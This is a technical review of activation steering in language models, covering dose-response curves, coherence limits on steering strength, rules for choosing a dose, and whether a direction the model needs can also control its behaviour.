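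These correlations are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The number of examples alone can move the probability most of the way from 0 to 1, and most of the omitted doses lay between doses used in the fit. The main analysis also covered only doses where the probability changed in one direction, between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The results support a regular response to dose within a working range, for probabilities averaged over many questions.

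### The test on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their prediction on generated text. Their eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. The twelve concepts included traits and topics such as joy, evil, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine.

For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 passages in the voice of the concept. The researchers built the usual steering vector by contrasting these passages with 500 that the steered model had produced from an empty prompt. At each dose, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, or 384 in all, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each one expressed the concept.

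The curves were mostly S-shaped. For the wider set of models, concepts and layers in the appendix, the researchers call the prediction partially verified, "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and results were less clean for lying than for joy. In some cases, as in the full-stop example, a range of doses made punctuation the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

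The judge also caused some irregularities. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured share of evil texts rose early, dipped and then rose again. The early rise came from texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt with examples of what not to count removed most of the false peak. The researchers also tried three other judges. Two instruction-tuned models gave similar S-shaped curves, while a small model without instruction tuning gave unreliable scores.

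The standard judging prompt accepted any word linked to the concept as a positive result, even if the sentence made no sense. This suits a theory about the probability of concept words, and the test is good evidence that steering makes such words more common in an orderly way. It is weaker evidence of graded control over a trait, because a string of cruel words would count as evil even if it were incoherent.

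### A test with questionnaires

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) used a measure that does not depend on concept words. In affective priming, psychologists ask people to write about an emotional memory and then see how the feeling changes their answers to other questions. Fan had Llama 3.1 8B play 100 people, using profiles based on their real survey answers, and compared the writing task with steering.

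One half of the study was about gratitude and the other about lack of control. In each half, the model either wrote about a memory and then answered the questionnaire, or skipped the writing and answered while steered. The gratitude direction was a difference of means between human accounts of feeling grateful and accounts of a morning routine. The lack-of-control direction contrasted incidents in which people lacked control with incidents in which they had it. Fan scaled each direction to length one and added it at layers 16, 17 and 18, at every token, with coefficients from 1.8 to 3.9.

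The questionnaire began with a manipulation check, which asks directly about the intended feeling. A closely related measure followed (feeling uplifted, or mental fatigue), and then a more distant one (concern for people hurt by tariffs, or a desire for predictability). All scores are on a scale of 1 to 7:

| Measure | Dose 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 | After emotional writing | After comparison writing |
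|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gratitude** (check) | 3.85 | 3.97 | 4.55 | 5.72 | 6.19 | 4.85 | 3.75 |
| Feeling uplifted | 3.51 | 3.73 | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.01 | 3.70 | 3.12 |
| Concern for others | 6.07 | 6.33 | 6.25 | 6.61 | 6.56 | 6.51 | 6.49 |
| Usable replies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| **Sense of control** (check) | 4.25 | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.39 | 3.90 | 4.53 |
| Fatigue | 2.65 | 3.59 | 3.73 | 4.06 | 4.49 | 2.64 | 2.21 |
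| Desire for predictability | 5.29 | 5.28 | 5.22 | 5.20 | 4.75 | 5.50 | 5.38 |
| Usable replies | 97% | 97% | 93% | 91% | 77% | 99% | 100% |

Both manipulation checks moved as intended at every step, with gratitude rising and the sense of control falling. Fan reports effect sizes as the average change per persona divided by the standard deviation of those changes. Relative to no steering, the effects on gratitude were 0.13, 0.58, 1.24 and 1.71, though the first was too small to distinguish from chance. The gratitude scores follow a rough S shape, with the largest gain between 2.5 and 3.2.

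For the sense of control, the effect sizes were −0.98, −1.01, −0.72 and −0.92. The average kept falling, but the personas' responses became more varied. Most of the change happened at the lowest dose, and the drop from 2.92 to 2.86 is smaller than the standard error of either average. The ordering is therefore less certain than for gratitude.

At the highest dose, 28 percent of the gratitude replies and 23 percent of the lack-of-control replies were unusable because no answer could be extracted, and the averages exclude these replies. The missing replies cannot explain the whole trend, since gratitude had already reached 5.72 at a dose where 97 percent were usable. But Fan chose the doses after a small pilot in which a coefficient of 4.5 produced an unusable reply, so the study covers a range already known to work fairly well.

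The other measures fit a graded control less well. Feeling uplifted and fatigue both rose steadily, but not in the same proportion to gratitude as after the writing task. At a coefficient of about 2.7, which matched the effect of writing on gratitude, interpolating between the tested doses gives an uplifted score of about 4.8, more than a point above the 3.70 that followed real writing. Concern for others went up and down across the doses. Desire for predictability fell to 4.75 at the highest dose and to 4.73 when Fan steered the other way with a coefficient of −2.5, although a graded control should not move a measure the same way at both ends.

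Steering away from gratitude with a coefficient of −2.5 lowered the gratitude score by only 0.10, whereas steering towards it with +2.5 raised the score by 0.70. This asymmetry suggests that the sign of the direction mattered, although the study had no random-direction control. It is less clear what the direction represents, because the human accounts differed in topic as well as feeling. A simple classifier that used only their vocabulary could distinguish the gratitude accounts from the morning routines perfectly. Reported gratitude may have increased partly because steering made the topic more prominent.

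### What the view still needs

The experiments support the claim that larger doses have larger effects over some range of doses. The claim would hold in general only if real concepts, sampled text and full-sized networks all behaved enough like the simplified model.

Real concepts overlap, so steering one can change another. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how a model's internal estimates of concepts change as it processes a story, found that the effect of steering varied systematically with the size of the vector, but that steering for sadness also affected anger. Von Rütte and colleagues steered with a direction for appropriate behaviour, which means helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. The model became either more compliant with both kinds of request or less compliant with both. Such a direction can still give graded control, but over something other than what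 its name suggests. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), simply adding a concept direction to the activations raised the probability of the unrelated word "friend". The paper proposes a different way of moving the activations, which provably minimizes changes to other concepts under the paper's assumptions.

There is another gap between the theory, which concerns the probability of the next token, and sampled text. As Taimeskhanov and colleagues note, concept words can become several times more likely and still be too rare to appear in samples. A measure based on samples would then look flat at low doses even though the probability was rising.

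In an example from mathematics, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter model on prompts unrelated to the concepts, then ran the resulting text through the unsteered model and measured activations along each concept's direction. The activations moved the intended way for 48 of 53 concepts. Yet in one set of comparisons where they had risen by 0.21 standard deviations, a judge rated the steered and unsteered texts the same 95 to 98 percent of the time. The shifts may have been small because the dose was low, but they show that an orderly internal effect need not be visible to a reader.

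Normalisation matters because it removes the guarantee that the concept's probability always rises. Consider two words, one from the concept and one from outside it. Let L be the concept word's lead in logits without steering and D its lead if the stream pointed entirely along the concept direction. If the stream starts perpendicular to that direction, the network rescales it to a fixed length, and later layers do nothing else, then the lead at relative dose g is

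(L + gD)/√(1 + g²)

When the prompt favours the other word (L is negative), the lead rises with every increase in dose, as the simplified model predicts. When the prompt already favours the concept, the lead peaks at a relative dose of g = D/L and then declines, because further increases shrink the prompt's contribution to the lead by more than they raise the added vector's. With L = 2 and D = 3, the lead rises from 2 to 3.6 at a relative dose of 1.5, then falls towards 3. In a real transformer, the added vector also changes what the later layers compute, which neither this formula nor the simplified model includes.

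Most of the evidence is also averaged. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to average probabilities and note that it describes the averages better than the raw data. An average can rise smoothly even if the response to each prompt switches abruptly at a different dose. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that the range of effective coefficients differed substantially between prompts, concepts and steering methods, so a smooth average curve is not enough to predict what a given dose will do to a particular reply.

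## The case that control exists only within a range of doses

On a second view, a larger dose gives more of the concept at first, but control also requires usable output. A working direction then has two thresholds, the dose at which the behaviour changes and the dose at which the text breaks down. If the behaviour changes first, the direction controls it at the doses in between; otherwise, the direction gives no control at any dose.

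On this view, a test at one dose can easily mislead. A direction may give control over a wide range of doses even if the dose tested was so high that it turned replies into repeated syllables, or too low to have a visible effect.

### Two thresholds for a single neuron

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) develops this idea for directions built into a transformer. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector v to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Adding more of v is ordinary activation addition, except that the direction comes from the model's weights instead of a difference of means.

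Liu measures the dose against a "coherence budget":

B = ‖h‖/‖v‖

The budget B is the number of copies of v that would match the length of the residual stream. Adding t copies gives g = t/B, which is the same as the relative dose. In the earlier example, the stream has length 100 and the vector has length 5, so the budget is 20 and a coefficient of 10 is half the budget.

Most neurons' vectors are nearly perpendicular to the stream, so the earlier formula for the cosine between the steered stream and the direction, which Liu calls the alignment, reduces to

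g/√(1 + g²)

The alignment rises almost in proportion to the dose at first, then levels off towards 1. Later layers rescale the stream before they use it, so Liu considers only alignment and ignores the added length. This is a simplification, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that a longer stream kept text more fluent at the same angle.

Under Liu's control-window law, coherent control exists if and only if the trigger is below the collapse ceiling. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour changes, and the collapse ceiling is the alignment at which the output degenerates. Positive and negative doses have separate triggers and ceilings, so a trigger must be compared with the ceiling for doses of the same sign.

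### Switching language and arithmetic

The cleanest examples are harmless switches in behavior that a simple program can score. Liu gave Llama 3.1 8B addition problems while adding the vector of one neuron in layer 19. The model added the numbers correctly up to an alignment of about 0.3, then began multiplying them. The output began to break down at about 0.75, and Liu puts the ceiling near 0.84. In terms of relative dose, the switch happened at about 0.31, a rotation of 17 degrees, and the ceiling is at 1.55, or 57 degrees.

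A neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switched the model's answers from English to Chinese at an alignment of 0.32, again with a ceiling of 0.84. It did so on all 12 test prompts, even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. For each of these two neurons, Liu also tested ten random control neurons from the same layer, matched for budget. None of them caused either switch, and the model kept producing correct sums or fluent English.

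The dose that triggers a behaviour varies with the behaviour. One neuron in Qwen3.5-2B made the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible", but only at an alignment of about 0.6, a rotation of 37 degrees.

The range of doses that appears to give control also depends on how much text the experimenter reads. At an alignment of 0.28, the language neuron switched most replies out of English from the first token. At 0.20, it took 96 tokens for half the replies to switch, and below about 0.18 they stayed in English. The arithmetic neuron did not change the answer within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses but did so by the eighth, so an experimenter who read only five tokens would have concluded that it had no effect.

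For some behaviours, Liu found no neuron with a trigger. A search of 1,200 Llama neurons found none that made the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, although the model did so readily when asked. A wider search of 57,344 neurons found many that made an opening brace more likely, but none that produced valid JSON on most prompts.

Another search was for a neuron that would make the model sort lists in descending instead of ascending order. The best candidates succeeded on 2 of 12 lists, both of which already began with their largest number. Disturbing many different neurons had the same effect on those two lists.

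### Can the window be predicted?

Liu acknowledges that the law is "close to a definition". If control means changing the behaviour while keeping the text coherent, then by definition it requires a dose that does both. The law is informative about models only if we can predict the trigger and the ceiling before steering.

For the ceiling, Liu steered with 24 random neurons in each of several models and recorded the relative dose at which the text became highly repetitive. The last two columns convert the average into an angle and an alignment:

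| Model | Relative dose at collapse | Rotation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 54° | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 55° | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 56° | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 58° | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 59° | 0.86 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 54° | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.79 | 61° | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 17° | 0.30 |

Seven of the eight models collapsed at similar angles, but Gemma collapsed at 17 degrees, about the rotation that the language and arithmetic switches needed in the other models. Liu attributes Gemma's result to its residual stream, whose length comes almost entirely from one dimension. Gemma 3 was also the outlier in Pinto's comparison of midpoint doses.

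These are averages, and individual neurons varied. Within the Qwen and Llama models, differences in budget explained 40 to 76 percent of the variation in the collapse dose.

Liu then tested the law on 15 new refusal-related neurons in five models, recording the predictions before steering. Liu calculated the predicted ceilings from each model's weights and one pass over ordinary text. Their average error was 0.14 on the alignment scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.23. In the first four fifths of the layers, the average error was about 0.07.

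Guessing 0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for every Gemma neuron gives an average error of 0.14 on Liu's figures, the same as the prediction's. The accuracy therefore comes from measuring the dose relative to the stream and knowing the model family. Once the budget accounts for the length of a neuron's vector, the other details of the prediction add little.

Liu's judgments about whether a window existed were even weaker evidence. They were right for 11 of the 15 neurons, but always guessing "yes" would have been right for ten. Part of the problem is that Liu estimates the trigger from the type of behaviour and the layer. This gave an estimate of 0.45 for nearly all the neurons, while the measured triggers ranged from 0.22 to 0.70.

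Liu also stated in advance that the law would be refuted if a neuron gave no coherent control even though its trigger was below its predicted ceiling, or if output collapsed far below that ceiling. By Liu's count, neither happened. Yet one neuron near the end of Qwen3-4B collapsed the output at 0.27, when the predicted ceiling was 0.74. Liu classed it separately because the behaviour never changed at any coherent dose, which left no trigger to compare with the ceiling, but such exemptions make the law hard to refute.

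### Windows for ordinary steering vectors

Liu expects the same inequality to hold for any direction but tested only single neurons. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, studied ordinary steering vectors in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each prompt, they took one completion that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. The ratio of the completions' probabilities measures the model's preference for the concept, and their sum measures what they call utility, because a badly disturbed model assigns low probability to both.

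Preference, measured in log-odds, rose in a straight line at small doses and then flattened. Utility was highest near a dose of zero and fell on both sides. Xu and colleagues modeled preference as a straight line multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the dose grows. The resulting curve explained at least 93 percent of the variation for every type of steering vector, but it has nine adjustable numbers, which makes the close fit less impressive. The utility measure is also flawed because it falls even if the steered model would give an equally good answer in different words.

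If quality starts to fall near a dose of zero, the usable range has no natural upper limit, and its width depends on how much quality loss the user will accept. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested this trade-off, inspired by Joseph Conrad's story of a ship in a storm. It steered prose between calm and storm in 224 settings, with relative doses from 0.05 to 0.5. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high doses, but coherence fell as the dose rose. Steering from calm to storm was easier than steering from storm to calm.

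The range between too small a dose and too large a one is sometimes very narrow. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. A later replication in Llama 3.1 8B used a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15, where the residual stream has a norm of about 15. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. The best coefficient was about half the residual stream's norm. At much smaller doses the model did not mention the tower, and at larger ones it produced strings such as "E E E E".

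The right dose also depended on the prompt. The model answered "Who are you?" as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. But when it was asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

At the best coefficient, 400 replies averaged 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores, calculated for each reply and then averaged, was 0.44. A reply with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so at least 56 percent of the replies scored zero on at least one of the three. An unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to mention the tower averaged 1.67 on the same measure.

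A coefficient of 11 is a relative dose of about 0.73, half the average dose at which Llama's output collapsed in Liu's experiments. The upper limit on the dose evidently depends on the direction, the prompt or the choice of tokens to steer, as well as on the model.

In a broader comparison, *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) also found that steering with features lowered accuracy in two Llama models, from 66 to 46 percent in the 8B model and from 87 to 73 percent in the 70B model. Prompting left accuracy about the same.

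*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and averaged 11 measures of side effects. Side effects generally grew with the strength of the intended effect, and no activation method had a stronger effect than a written prompt without causing more side effects. In the 2B model, adding a difference-of-means vector at its best overall dose raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 2, but lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. A prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 while lowering relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01.

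Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. When they reversed the direction, the improvement disappeared or became a loss, so some side effects come from overlap between concepts rather than from general damage.

### The largest effect within a fixed loss

Raj used this trade-off to choose the steering coefficient. He took four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and steered seven behaviours both up and down in each, for 56 cases in total. For each behaviour, he chose the layer where steering had the most effect. He then tried coefficients up to 2 in steps of 0.5 and kept the one with the largest effect among those whose side effects stayed within a limit.

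The cost was the drop in accuracy on three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of an everyday scene). The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Even the lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within it on all three tests. If no dose qualified, the model stayed unsteered. Raj then froze each choice and repeated the measurements on new questions:

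| Allowed loss | Cases with steering | Passed the retest | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

To pass the retest, a case had to show a clear effect on the behaviour and again stay within the limit on all three tests. Across the 109 different interventions Raj selected, the average gain barely changed, from 0.125 during selection to 0.124 in the retest, on a scale where 1 would be a complete switch of answers. With the allowed loss set at 1 point, 23 of the 24 steered cases kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

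Raj notes that statistical uncertainty may explain some of those failures. Suppose steering switches 6 percent of 1,500 answers between right and wrong, equally in both directions. The true loss is zero, but the margin of error is more than one point, so the case fails. The jump from 37.5 to 72.7 percent therefore partly reflects the size of the tests.

Raj compared each intervention with 20 vectors of each control type described earlier: random, label-shuffled and matched for disturbance. None of the three types had an average gain above 0.014 in any model.

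Individual shuffled vectors had more effect than their average suggests. The real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled vectors in only 72.5 percent of cases, and in 53 percent for Llama 3.1. A likely reason is that shuffling can leave a vector pointing partly along the real direction or partly against it, so opposite effects cancel in the average.

Doses chosen at the 3-point limit on three tests still harmed other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the sample had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6 percent. Larger relative doses were associated with larger losses.

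Raj selected these doses using multiple-choice questions, so he also had the models write free answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

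Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering up slightly lowered refusal, and steering either way increased hallucination. These averages also leave out some of the worst failures, because Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of three answers before judging. In each excluded set, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, at doses that had met the limit during selection. A dose range measured on multiple-choice questions can therefore be too wide for free text, or free text may have no such range.

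### Rules for choosing a dose

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a rule from their simplified model. Their formula for each word's steered probability implies

dp/dα = p(M(z) − M̄)

M(z) is the word's log-odds, defined earlier, and M̄ is the average log-odds over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. M̄ rises with the dose, so a word gains probability until M̄ passes M(z), then loses probability. In the earlier four-word example, the second concept word peaks at a dose of about 0.86. At a dose of 2, the concept words together have 99 percent of the probability, but one of them alone has 87 percent.

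Words outside the concept peak at lower doses than words inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore expect a "sweet spot" where the concept is already common but the model still has several words to choose from. They suggest finding it in two steps:

1. Find the largest dose before clear degeneration, such as nearly all the probability falling on a few tokens or the output no longer depending on the prompt.
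2. Below that dose, choose the one that gives the most of the concept while the loss of quality stays under a set limit. The loss could be the rise in cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity.

The theory narrows the search without supplying either number. Raj's procedure is much like the second step, with test accuracy in place of cross-entropy.

Yang and colleagues instead choose the dose with the highest average harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency scores. A plain average can be highest with no steering at all, because an unsteered model already scores well on relevance and fluency. The harmonic mean avoids this because it is zero for any reply that lacks the concept. It also fixes how the three scores trade off against each other, which may not suit someone who cares more about fluency than about the concept.

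*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) sets a target level of coherence and searches for the coefficient that produces it. The search starts with the range from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If the text is more coherent than the target, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Ten halvings narrow the range to less than 0.01. This compares methods fairly at equal coherence, but the search can fail if coherence does not fall steadily as the coefficient rises.

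All these rules set the same dose for every prompt and token. But in the simplified model, the dose at which a word's probability peaks varies with the context, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend adapting the dose to the prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes several ways to change the dose as the model writes. One method compares the next-token probabilities with and without a strong trial push, and steers weakly where the push would change little. Another measures how strongly the concept already appears in the activations, and steers harder where it is weak. Simpler schedules steer only the first few tokens or let the dose decay over the reply.

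Yang and colleagues tested a method from *Steer Like the LLM* that learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each token. When they applied it at every layer of the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2. That was more than prompting did, but the method also caused more side effects.

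## The case that a behaviour can depend on a direction that does not control it

A car needs petrol to move, but filling a half-full tank does not make it go faster, whereas pressing the accelerator does. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, use this comparison to distinguish genes that a biological process merely requires from genes that set how far or how fast it goes. Some concept directions may be more like petrol than the accelerator. Removing one would stop the behaviour, but adding more of it would do little at any dose. Under Liu's law, control fails because the text breaks down before the behaviour changes. Here the text could stay coherent, and the addition would fail because the behaviour also needs something that the direction does not supply.

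### Four properties of a direction

Experiments on a concept direction can establish four different things:

| Property | What the experimenter must show |
|---|---|
| Decodability | A classifier can tell from the activations whether the concept is present |
| Necessity | Removing the direction weakens the behaviour, and removing a random direction does not |
| Sufficiency | Adding the direction produces the behaviour at some dose, in some contexts |
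| Controllability | Over a known range of doses, the behaviour moves in an ordered, predictable way on most inputs while the output stays coherent |

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes two degrees of decodability. A concept is weakly decodable if a linear classifier recognises it in new examples of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the same classifier, without retraining, stays accurate when the experimenter alters the input so that the concept itself changes. Even strong decodability does not show that the model uses the information, because readable information may have no causal connection to the output (*Representation Without Control*, 2026).

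A test of necessity needs a random-direction control that disturbs the model. In Jalal-Kamali's ablation experiment, removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but hardly affected the number of clarifying questions.

Sufficiency, as defined here, requires only that one dose work on some prompts. The Eiffel Tower feature met that standard, although a dose that worked for one prompt did not work for another.

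Control theory uses "controllability" differently, to describe which states an operator can reach. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines a language model's reachable set as all the outputs that some control input can produce from a given starting text. For more than 97 percent of the sampled Wikipedia passages, a prompt of at most ten tokens could make the model produce the passage's actual next token. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) calls a system controllable over a set of outputs if it can reach every output in the set from every starting state.

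Neither definition requires the behaviour to rise or fall steadily with the dose. If doses of 1, 2 and 3 produced a behaviour 90, 10 and 60 percent of the time, all three rates would be reachable, but the dose would make a poor control. Cheng and colleagues list a separate assumption, "calibration", under which the output is a direct function of the control variable, which is closer to what a user of steering wants from a coefficient.

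### A toy model of dependence without control

A small invented model is enough to prove that necessity does not imply controllability. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a language model. Suppose a behaviour has two ingredients, x₁ and x₂, and the concept direction sets only x₁. For clarifying questions, x₁ might be a sense that the request is vague, and x₂ a sense that the user is available to answer. The probability of the behaviour is

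P = σ(4(min(x₁, x₂) − 1))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the usual S-shaped function. Because min picks the smaller of the two numbers, the behaviour is likely only if both ingredients are present.

At x₁ = x₂ = 2, the probability is σ(4) = 0.98. Removing the direction sets x₁ to 0 and lowers the probability to σ(−4) = 0.02, so the direction passes the test of necessity. When x₁ and x₂ both start at 0, the probability is also 0.02. Increasing x₁ leaves the smaller number at 0, so no dose can raise the probability above 0.02.

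Replacing min with max reverses both results, because either ingredient is then enough by itself. A third version, which takes the average of x₁ and x₂, falls in between:

| Starting point (x₁, x₂) | Intervention | P with min | P with max | P with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (2, 2) | Remove x₁ | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | None | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
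| (0, 0) | Add 2 to x₁ | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | Add 4 to x₁ | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| (0, 2) | None | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | Add 2 to x₁ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The average version has the same form as Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which steering and the evidence in the prompt add in log-odds. When contributions add, a large enough dose can always make up for a missing ingredient, and removing the direction and adding it both have an effect. The graded-control view and this one therefore differ largely over how a direction combines with the rest of the computation.

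The last two rows show that a direction can pass both tests and still not control the behaviour. With min, adding 2 to x₁ works on a prompt where x₂ is already 2, so the direction is sufficient in some contexts as well as necessary. On any prompt, the probability rises until x₁ reaches x₂ and then stays flat, at 0.02 if x₂ is 0, 0.50 if x₂ is 1 and 0.98 if x₂ is 2.

If a third of the prompts fall into each of these groups and x₁ starts at 0, the average probability rises from 0.02 to 0.34 at a dose of 1 and 0.50 at a dose of 2, then levels off. A plot of the average alone would look like a convincing dose-response curve, even though a third of the prompts never respond.

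### AND gates and OR gates in transformers

The min and max models are graded versions of the logical operations AND and OR. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses AND and OR to explain a similar disagreement between experiments. Activation patching overwrites some of a model's activations with activations from a different prompt. To find which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, an experimenter can copy activations from an altered prompt into a run on the normal prompt. Copying activations from the normal prompt into a run on the altered prompt shows which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour.

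If a component needs both A and B, disrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disrupting only one does not break it. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that neither kind of result implies the other.

They give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Disrupting the head's output breaks the completion. Restoring only that output in a run on random words does not bring "Prize" back, because "Peace" is still missing. A "Nobel" direction added to unrelated text could fail for the same reason. (The parallel isn't exact, since patching restores activations from a real run and steering adds the same vector everywhere.)

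*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the disagreement to classify connections inside a model. Connections that matter only under disruption belong to AND gates, those that matter only under restoration belong to OR gates, and those that matter under both belong to "adders", the counterpart of the average version above. The order of testing also matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that a search restoring one component at a time can miss an AND gate completely or recover only one of its inputs.

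Researchers have found structures like OR gates in real transformers. When they ablate certain attention heads, backup heads partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so ablation revealed only about 30 percent of the original component's contribution. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes this kind of redundancy as very common in neural networks and infers that ablation studies probably miss many more components than researchers expect. A direction may therefore be a good control for a behaviour even if ablating it leaves the behaviour largely intact.

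### Other reasons for a gap

Adding a direction may have little effect because the behaviour is already near its ceiling. For example, a direction could control a behaviour completely, with probability σ(4(x − 1)) when the activation's component along the direction is x. At x = 2, removing the direction lowers the probability by 96 percentage points, but adding another 2 raises it by less than 2 points. On those prompts, the direction would wrongly appear to be necessary for the behaviour but unable to control it. Testing the addition on prompts where the behaviour is rare avoids this mistake.

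A behaviour may also depend on several directions together, in which case adding one supplies only part of what produces it. Refusal is the usual example of a behaviour with a single direction that passes both tests. However, later work, including *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), finds that some kinds of refusal involve more than one dimension.

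The two tests also tend to use different inputs. Experimenters remove a direction on prompts that normally produce the behaviour, where the other components it needs are active. They add the direction on prompts that don't produce the behaviour, where many of those components may be inactive. In the min model, the first test starts at (2, 2) and the second at (0, 0), which explains the whole gap between their results. Adding the direction on prompts that nearly produce the behaviour would be a fairer test, but the result would apply only to such prompts.

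Finally, adding a vector can push activations outside the range that occurred in training. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such departures with several common methods, including changes along a difference of means. Some are harmless because the change does not affect what later layers compute. They call others pernicious because the unusual activations trigger pathways that are inactive on ordinary text. Those pathways may block the intended effect or produce it. If they produce it, addition succeeds even though the model does not normally use the direction that way.

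Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject or choose between "he" and "she". The pathways had no effect on any test prompt, but unusual activations could switch them on. Liu and Chen then made about 1.4 million interventions and, for each one, turned the pathways off to see whether the answer depended on them.

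On the pronoun task, interventions that gave the right answer through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the other successful ones. Checking that the steered activations look ordinary therefore cannot rule out that an intervention worked through such a pathway. Directions found by numerical optimisation were especially likely to work this way. When the pathways were of a kind that drove individual neurons outside their normal range, they accounted for most of the answer in 81 to 100 percent of those directions' successes on the pronoun task.

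These pathways were artificial, and in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models at most 0.8 percent of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, one search that excluded the main directions for the task found candidate pathways, and about 30 percent of its successes on verb agreement depended on such neurons. The check works poorly for pathways that keep each neuron within its normal range but combine neurons in an unusual way, so the low figures do not rule those out. Which pathway produces the behaviour may not matter to someone who only wants the behaviour, but it matters to anyone who takes a successful addition as evidence of how the model normally works.

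### Does removing one direction test necessity?

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that removing one direction usually leaves the information in place, which calls into question the removal test that the case so far relies on. Jiang used probes, which are classifiers trained to read a quantity from the activations. After removing the direction a probe relied on, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained.

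The models were small networks of five types, including transformers, with four layers and vectors of 128 numbers. Each learned to track a changing quantity: whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones, how a series of swaps and rotations had rearranged three objects, or how deeply a sequence of brackets was nested. Four training runs for each combination of the three tasks and five architectures gave 60 cases. In 58 of them, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

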